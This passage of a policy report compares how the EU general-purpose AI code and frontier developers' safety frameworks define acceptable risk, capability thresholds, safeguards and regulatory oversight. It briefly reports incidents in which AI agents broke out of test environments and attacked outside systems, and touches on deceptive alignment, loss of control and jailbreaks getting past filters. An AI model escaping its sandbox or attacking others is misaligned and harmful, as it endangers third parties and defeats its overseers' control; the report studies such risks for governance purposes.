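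Martino Lena objects that the code requires providers to justify their criteria but leaves them too much discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much justification to give. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which a provider has to make a value judgement, and that providers disclose what they decided at each. If "how much risk is acceptable" were on the list, providers would have to give an answer or admit that they had none, and the AI Office could compare the answers. She doesn't want the regulator to set the standard itself, because she thinks that is over-optimistic when the technology moves so fast.

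A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre addresses another weakness of capability tiers. It proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that pairs capability triggers with safety benchmarks and would reserve the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for some models. The benchmarks would give the AI Office evidence that capability tests leave out, but they would not set a limit on risk.

### What changed between the drafts

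The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* reports that three of the first draft's four areas dealt with systemic risk: one covered identifying and assessing it, one technical safeguards and one governance. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts say they refined the commitments and measures after comments on the second draft but kept the objectives. They presented the third draft as the basis for the final round.

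Under one draft of the code, providers were to define criteria for judging whether safeguards made a systemic risk acceptable, "separating risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers". This description comes from a summary by the legal publisher Lexis+, written when the code was still due on 2 May 2025.

The final text, published about ten weeks later, has no such division. It requires a tier that the model hasn't reached, but the provider may treat that tier as the point where it would stop or merely where it would add stronger filters. If a later model reaches the top tier, the provider can satisfy this part of the measure by defining another one above it. In the invented table, the developer would have to write a Tier 4 if a model carried out whole attacks unaided. If the Lexis+ summary is accurate, the drafters dropped a requirement that every signatory say which tier it considered unacceptable.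 The code now relies on the duty to justify the criteria for that purpose.

### Who checks the decision

The first check takes place inside the company. Commitment 8 requires a signatory to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who checks that the process works (assurance). The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, found that this allocation needed more clarification than the commitment's other two measures, on resources and risk culture, and supplied a checklist for it.

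After release, a signatory must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with both versions could test the company's claims about how well its safeguards work. The signatory may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary. The AI Office held a workshop on who counts as qualified and independent and published a report on the question, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

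In February 2026 the AI Office also set up a taskforce of signatories, which it chairs, to encourage them to apply the code consistently. The taskforce discussed forecasts of when models will reach the next risk tier in March, and marginal-risk clauses in July. The forecasts matter to the AI Office because a company that expects to reach a tier within months may not have built the safeguards that tier requires.

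For the code's first year, the AI Office could do little more than talk to providers. The Act's duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only a year later, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. When Anthropic limited access to Mythos in 2026, for example, the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without getting access to the model, which Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI voluntarily offered the Commission access to its cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

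Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It has a panel of 60 independent expert advisers, a lead scientific adviser and a tool for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. It is also building secure environments for testing the most advanced models itself, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September, citing the German technology site Heise.

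The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, both date the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, perhaps because Virkkunen wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

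The requests went to more than thirty companies and concerned safety and copyright, according to a Commission spokesman cited in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). On safety, the AI Office asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, which are all parts of the process that leads to an acceptance decision. The Commission's public descriptions of the requests do not mention a question about how much risk a provider accepts.

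The requests followed incidents over the summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into the systems of three organisations. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

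The November questions bear more directly on the decision to accept a model's risks. They cover how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites a report by the news site Rapporteur. Under the code, a serious incident can justify reassessing the whole framework if it suggests that a model's risks are not acceptable. If a company left its criteria unchanged after its agents attacked outsiders, the AI Office could ask why it still considers them adequate.

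The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some specialists think it doesn't apply to these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official said it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The code's wording does extend to development, since Measure 4.2 also covers the decision to proceed with it. But the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act.

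Virkkunen told reporters in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible. Later that month, three civil society organisations, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to ensure that the Commission also used its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to verify those claims. This concern applies especially to acceptance decisions, because the provider sets the criteria, estimates the risk and chooses the safety margin. Even an official who reads all of a Model Report is mostly checking the company's reasoning against evidence the company supplied.

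### What the public can see

The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and Model Report, which Article 78 of the Act requires it to keep confidential. Under Measure 10.2 of the chapter, signatories publish summaries of both documents only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Many also voluntarily publish frameworks and system cards.

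A company whose published framework covers only capabilities and safeguards may have given the AI Office a numerical limit that it did not publish. Similarly, Mistral could have sent the AI Office a framework even though METR's list of published frameworks includes none from Mistral.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, relies much more on publication than the EU code does. Large developers must publicly describe the capability thresholds they use for catastrophic risks and how they review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It gives no probability, referring only to a "foreseeable and material risk". It also doesn't require a developer to find the risk acceptable before release,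 as Measure 4.2 does. A developer can therefore comply by publishing clear capability thresholds and following its own framework, without deciding how likely a catastrophe is. If it breaks its published commitments, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

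## What do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define as unacceptable?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind only four days before, and all three have since rewritten them. When METR compared the industry's frameworks in December 2025, the versions in force were Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued five more versions, Google DeepMind had issued one more, and OpenAI had added a second framework for regulators.

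Each company lists capabilities that require safeguards, and most of these are quite specific. Each also describes how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place, but uses words such as "acceptable" and "sufficiently" and gives no probability.

### Anthropic

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not specify what those levels were.

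In practice, Anthropic relied mainly on capability thresholds and safeguard requirements. It introduced them under those names in version 2.0 of its policy, on 15 October 2024, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research into the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work" and the ability to speed up AI development dramatically.

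A model that reached one of these thresholds needed a higher AI Safety Level (ASL), Anthropic's term for a package of technical and operational safeguards. For the threshold on entry-level research, the company also had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and explaining how it had reduced them (Anthropic, 2026). According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic had to delay deployment if the safeguards weren't ready and limit the risk as best it could in the meantime, and it had not yet defined the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4.

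Anthropic considered the size of risks when it adjusted these requirements. In version 2.2, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the filters) than from theft. In its view, the few employees able to steal the model did not "significantly affect the risk level". This argument depends on how much extra risk counts as significant, which the changelog doesn't specify.

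Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the point at which a model might become dangerous. In October 2024 the company replaced that number with informal estimates, saying that the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. The old policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now considers this a mistake, because if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections determine how fast the industry moves. The new policy therefore separates Anthropic's plans as a company from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it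 cannot commit to following alone. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". Anthropic's strictest standard for remaining risk is now among the industry recommendations.

The clearest example of that standard is the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. In Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, it applies to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. For these systems, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to block this kind of help. This requirement sets a minimum performance for safeguards, but defines it by an earlier product rather than an amount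 of risk.

The industry recommendation for the same threshold goes further. A developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. This is close to a risk threshold expressed in words, since it limits an increase in probability and specifies the severity of the harm. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

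In the invented case, the unfiltered model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and the filters bring it back down to 1.2 in 100,000. The wording is loose enough that a developer could argue either way about whether the remaining 20% increase over the original chance is "significant". Like a capability threshold, the standard also doesn't account for how many people try.

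Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks but a detailed one for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If AI systems normally become nine times more effective in a year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, they would have to become 81 times more effective in a year.

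Once a model reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and publish its findings with an outside review. These plans don't include an automatic stop. Commitments to delay appear only in an appendix about competitors, though Anthropic says it can still choose to pause in other circumstances.

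#### Do Anthropic's Risk Reports set a limit?

Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has also promised regular Risk Reports, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Under version 3.4, it publishes one every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse the residual risk, which the policy calls "remaining absolute risk", and then give an overall assessment. A risk threshold would limit this residual risk, and a published estimate of it would be more informative than a test score.

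However, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to state in a report what level of risk would be too high. Anthropic instead has to explain whether the expected benefits justify the risks it has identified, so a risk that would be unacceptable in one model could be acceptable in a more useful one.

Anthropic's policy weighs risks against benefits, which is a reasonable way to decide, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. The British nuclear industry also weighs the cost of making a plant safer, but only where the risk of death is below a fixed limit. Anthropic's policy also allows for the possibility that the company will describe a model's risk as significant in absolute terms and still proceed, partly because other developers' models pose similar risks.

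Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to proceed. They then notify the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company. Anthropic must get an outside review if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the report's public version. The trust can also request a review.

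### OpenAI

OpenAI began with a much clearer rule. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), published on 18 December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and autonomy. Each model received one score before safeguards and another afterwards. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its "post-mitigation score" was medium or below, and would continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

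OpenAI set this rule in advance, it applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and a high score would have blocked a release. The rule therefore looks like a risk threshold in words, but OpenAI defined the scores by what a model could do. In the CBRN area, medium meant that a model gave existing experts meaningfully better help to create a known threat. High meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Neither definition included how many people would try to create a threat or how many would die.

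OpenAI planned to run the same tests on the model with and without its safeguards. The score with safeguards would measure what a user could still get from the model. In this report's terms, OpenAI set a capability threshold for the whole system and used it as a risk-acceptance criterion. It described its levels as "speculative" and said they would need refining.

#### What changed in April 2025

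Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, High and Critical. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It has High cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

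OpenAI's framework allows it to deploy a model with High capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also requires such safeguards during development. OpenAI had not specified what those development safeguards would be, so the framework requires it to halt further development until it has done so. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability. The missing standard became a practical problem on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

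Suppose a model can teach a novice to make a known agent, but its filters block nearly all of that help. Under the beta, OpenAI would have tested the model with its filters on and released it if it scored medium. Under version 2, the model counts as High however good its filters are. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, then reads a report on the safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough.

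OpenAI moved from judging models by a score after mitigation to judging them by their capabilities and safeguards. The old scores also measured capabilities, so they weren't a limit on risk in the full sense. But OpenAI no longer names in advance a result that would stop a release.

In its change log, OpenAI explains that it wanted to clarify how capabilities, risks and safeguards relate, and that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. This is a good reason, because a company that monitors accounts and bans those that look dangerous lowers the risk without changing the model's score on a capability test. OpenAI also expected to depend more on safeguards. Its models up to then, it wrote, had been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards. It dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no part in its operations.

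*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, disagrees with the decision to drop the lower levels, arguing that they helped readers think about how dangerous different models were. The loss seems minor, since a medium score had never prevented anything.

A more serious objection, from another LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is that the new standard for High models is "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk sounds like the right standard for any dangerous capability. By contrast, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the update sets stronger requirements for what sufficiently minimising the risk means in practice.

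For each way a severe harm could happen, OpenAI has to identify safeguards, a method of measuring how well they work, and a level of effectiveness they must reach. The report to the Safety Advisory Group must also assess the residual risk. These requirements make the decision better informed than the word "sufficiently" suggests, and the critics underrate them. But the critics are right that there is no fixed limit, because OpenAI sets the required effectiveness separately for each deployment and doesn't say how much residual risk the group may accept.

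The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group must also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose.

OpenAI defines severe harm more precisely, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its framework doesn't set a maximum probability for such harm.

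The rewrite also made the Critical capability threshold stricter for cybersecurity and looser for biology. Under the 2023 beta, a model had Critical cyber capability if it could exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Under version 2, from 2025, it only has to do so in many well-defended critical systems, which is easier to achieve. In biology, the beta rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone at all to create a known threat, and version 2 has no such provision at that level.

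### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind (2024) published the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. It set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Google DeepMind (2025) reorganised the second version, published on 4 February 2025, around misuse and "deceptive alignment", the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Version 3.0, published in September 2025, has a section headed "Summary of Risk Acceptance Criteria". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that this version extended the company's safety reviews from public releases to large internal deployments of models that had reached certain capability levels.

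Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is unusual in defining its CBRN and cyber thresholds by additional expected harm. A model reaches the CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the cyber level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

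These thresholds are closer to a level of risk than OpenAI's because they refer to expected harm. However, they describe inherent risk and do not quantify "severe scale". Google DeepMind still decides whether a model has reached a level mainly by testing its capabilities, with "early warning evaluations" designed to flag the model before it reaches that level.

With this wording, outsiders can't tell what a model would have to do to reach the cyber level. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the EU code, has a more testable version. It sets one cyber tier at the point where a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Anyone with the right tests could check whether a model has reached that tier, although the tier doesn't specify how much harm to expect and METR doesn't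 present the template as ideal.

#### What makes the remaining risk acceptable

Google DeepMind is more direct than Anthropic and OpenAI about which risks are acceptable. It treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model lacks the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe harm. For such a model, the capability levels alone serve as the risk-acceptance criterion.

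For a model that has reached a misuse level, the main condition for public release is that the safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level". On its own, this condition is circular, because it defines an acceptable risk as one that safeguards have made acceptable.

Google DeepMind's framework lists what its reviewers may consider: how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will release the model, what other companies' models already offer, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. The frequency of attempts is part of the risk calculation that capability thresholds leave out. If 2,000 people a year were trying to make a biological weapon instead of 200, the reviewers would have grounds to demand stronger safeguards. They would be right to estimate risk this way, but the framework states no limit to compare their estimate with.

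The company acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It wants safeguards to be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". So the acceptable level of risk may depend partly on what the safeguards cost, as it does under the ALARP principle.

Google DeepMind's security requirements are flexible too. For both the CBRN and the cyber level, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on the second level of a scale by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. But the company may accept weaker security that it considers adequate, for instance because similar models have no better protection or the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

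For misuse, Google DeepMind's condition on residual risk applies only to external releases, not to internal use or further development. For machine-learning research, it also covers high-risk internal deployments. A model reaches one of the research thresholds if it can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger security at that point, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

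Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but not severe. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which is vaguer than Anthropic's named officers or OpenAI's advisory group. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page still had version 3.1 in late July 2026.

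### What the companies wrote for the EU code

OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code and as the framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

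The document defines three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. For cyber offence and CBRN, Tier 2 largely repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High capability, and Tier 3 repeats its definition of Critical. OpenAI says the cyber tiers also incorporate "risk estimates and other suitable metrics", which the code allows, but the published descriptions contain no estimates.

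OpenAI's summary sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the code requires them for all four of its specified risks. OpenAI considers its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The confidential version for the AI Office may include tiers.

OpenAI says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for cyber, CBRN and loss-of-control risks. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", it won't deploy the model without further safeguards. As described, the decision compares a risk estimate directly with a limit, but OpenAI discloses neither in the summary. The only safety margin it describes concerns capabilities, where it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had.

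The document also sets a far lower bar for severe harm, starting at about the same scale as Senate Bill 53, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. Yet the capability descriptions stayed almost the same. If OpenAI had derived them from a maximum acceptable risk, such a large change in the definition of severe harm would probably have changed them too, or OpenAI would have had to explain why it didn't. This suggests that OpenAI based the thresholds on judgements about which abilities are worrying, not on a calculation like the one in the invented case.

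The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the code.

Google DeepMind seems to have adapted its main framework instead. Version 3.1 has sections on "risk identification" and "risk acceptance determination", the same headings METR uses in its template for the code. The company also reassesses an updated model if new capabilities could undermine its justification for accepting the risks, which is close to what the code requires for a Model Report. Anthropic keeps legal requirements out of its policy and deals with them in separate documents, such as its compliance framework for Senate Bill 53.

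### Which parts of the thresholds have numbers?

All three companies are precise about some things. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic specifies a doubling of the pace of progress and a fivefold limit on cost. In its threshold for novel biological weapons, Anthropic describes the harm as comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and estimates that a model would have to replace the expertise of hundreds of specialists.

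These figures describe capabilities and severity but not the probability of harm, which is the hardest of the three to estimate. Google DeepMind points out that thresholds for AI research are easier to assess partly because a developer can observe how much AI speeds up its own work, and doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into such research than it does. For misuse, the developer has to predict what attackers will get out of a model, and they may try harder than its testers did.

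The companies also measure uplift against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. This stops a threshold from rising as each generation of models becomes ordinary. In most cases, the companies still use their own judgement to decide how much risk to accept after a model has crossed the threshold, as the middle column of the following table shows.

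| Framework and threshold | What must follow | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025):** substantial uplift to moderately resourced state CBRN programmes | Safeguards stronger than ASL-3 | Capability threshold and safeguard requirement, under a general promise of "acceptable" risk |
| **Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026):** significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better; a strong argument that users are not significantly more likely to cause catastrophe is recommended | Capability threshold and safeguard requirement; the recommendation is close to a risk level in words |
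| **Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026):** models replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Security projects, logging, alignment tests and an externally reviewed Risk Report | Capability threshold and safeguard requirement |
| **OpenAI beta (December 2023):** a high score after mitigation, such as helping anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | No deployment | Capability threshold used as a risk-acceptance criterion, though labelled as a risk level |
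| **OpenAI 2 (April 2025), High:** meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment | Capability threshold and safeguard requirement, with an undefined risk level in words |
| **OpenAI 2 (April 2025), Critical:** exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, without human help | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Capability threshold that decides until those safeguards exist |
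| **Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026):** CBRN uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Security Level 2+ or security judged adequate; "acceptable" residual risk before external release | Capability threshold worded as inherent risk, flexible safeguard requirement and undefined risk level in words |
| **Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026):** cyber uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | The same as for CBRN | The same as for CBRN |

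## What did the other developers publish, and how many stated a level of risk?

By December 2025, nine companies besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver, G42, Cohere and Magic. Mistral still had none in June 2026. Most of the nine set capability thresholds, as the three largest developers do. Meta ties its thresholds to the harms it wants to prevent, xAI published numerical limits in 2025, and NVIDIA and Naver rank risks with scores or matrices.

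### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, names catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could lead to them, and lists the abilities a model would need to make each scenario happen. Meta then tests for those abilities. One outcome is the automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the matching scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, far more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without frontier AI.

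Meta lists an outcome only if it meets four criteria. Meta must be able to trace a plausible path to the outcome and simulate part of that path. The harm must be catastrophic, and it must be impossible to cause at that scale or cost with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. It must also be immediate or beyond repair. Harms that build up gradually may therefore fall outside the framework, and Meta says it handles them through other processes.

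This is the "outcome-based" approach that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but Meta doesn't state the highest probability of an outcome that it will accept. It sorts models into three levels instead:

- **Moderate or lower:** the model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario.
- **High:** deploying the model could substantially contribute to one.
- **Critical:** continuing to develop the model could do so, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the setting it has planned.

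Meta calls these levels "risk thresholds" and defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in the outcome. This definition covers the model's part in a scenario, but not how likely the scenario is or how many people it would kill. In the invented biological case, the unfiltered model triples a novice's chance of success, so it is surely a material factor no matter how many people attempt an attack.

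Meta's rule for the risk that remains after safeguards is more definite than Google DeepMind's "acceptable level". Meta first assigns a level to the model without safeguards. If that level is High, it deploys the model only after showing that safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate or lower model. OpenAI's 2023 beta worked in much the same way. Meta defines "moderate" by what the system could contribute to a scenario, so its rule is also a capability threshold for the whole system, used as a risk-acceptance criterion. For Critical models, Meta allows further development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it explains elsewhere that safeguards must bring these models down to the moderate level too.

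#### The numbers in Meta's tests

Meta attaches figures to some of the tests behind these levels. For cyberattacks, it begins with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten tries at each. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category stays at the moderate level. If the model reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and delays deployment until harder tests are finished. Meta then confirms the High rating if the model completes even one break-in to a realistic corporate network without setting off any alerts.

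For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of the results it would want before releasing a model above the moderate level. The system should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, a set of test requests that includes information useful for such weapons, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each of a typical range of attacks on its safeguards. A system could therefore meet the example while giving unsafe answers to one in five requests, or three in five under attack. Meta says it may raise the figures for more capable models or riskier deployments.

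These percentages are hard to reconcile with Meta's main rule, under which a system counts as moderate only if it cannot contribute substantially to any scenario. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen might contribute substantially with a fraction of its answers. Meta would have to show that the fifth of answers that get through don't add up to substantial help, and its framework contains no such calculation.

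#### From "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations"

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta pledged to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't mitigate the risk. Version 2 mostly replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute". This makes the thresholds stricter, because a model becomes a material factor in an attack well before it becomes essential.

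Meta made the consequences of reaching a threshold milder. According to the change log, the measure for Critical models went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for High models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is a little smaller than the new labels suggest, since the old pledge to stop also applied only when mitigation had failed. But Meta no longer names a level at which stopping is the default. Its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company also considers a model's benefits when judging what level of risk is appropriate.

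### xAI's limits on test results

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), dated 20 February, covered only future models that the company was not yet developing. xAI planned to update it within three months and took six. The finished version, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), appeared on 20 August and contained two numerical limits, which xAI called its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment.

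xAI's first limit concerns misuse. The company worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to build a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and required its systems to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted ones. The second limit concerns loss of control and uses MASK, an honesty test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The model's dishonesty rate had to stay below one in two.

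xAI fixed both rules in advance, and as written a bad result would block deployment, so they are genuine risk-acceptance criteria. They are also easier to check than a promise of "acceptable" risk. But neither states a level of risk.

#### Why one in 20 is not a level of risk

Suppose the developer in the invented biological case finds that its filtered model answers 4 per cent of restricted questions, which is within xAI's limit. Assume, as a rough approximation, that the filters also reduce the model's uplift to 4 per cent of its unfiltered level. A year later the developer trains a far more capable model, which would give a novice a one in 100 chance of success without filters. The developer improves nothing else, and with filters the new model also answers 4 per cent of the questions.

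| | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions answered | 4% | 4% |
| Uplift per attempt without filters | 2 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| Added attacks a year without filters, from 200 attempts | 0.004 | About 2 |
| Added attacks a year with filters | 0.00016 (one every 6,250 years) | About 0.08 (one every 12 or 13 years) |
| Limit of one in 20 | Met | Met |

Both models pass, although the second adds about 500 times as much risk. The test measures how often the model answers, but not how much its answers help or how many people try to use them.

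The rate is an imperfect measure even of the filters, because users can ask again. If every attempt had an independent 4 per cent chance of getting through, somebody who tried 17 wordings of the same question would have an even chance of an answer. Real attempts aren't independent. A model that refuses one wording will often refuse similar ones, but a single good jailbreak may get it to answer all of the questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. xAI ran its jailbreak test with single-turn templates, which don't show what a patient user could get over a long conversation.

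xAI's first limit is therefore a safeguard requirement with a performance standard. A developer can derive such a standard from a limit on risk, as in the invented case. xAI published the standard without a limit on risk behind it, and did not explain why it chose one in 20 over one in 10 or one in 1,000.

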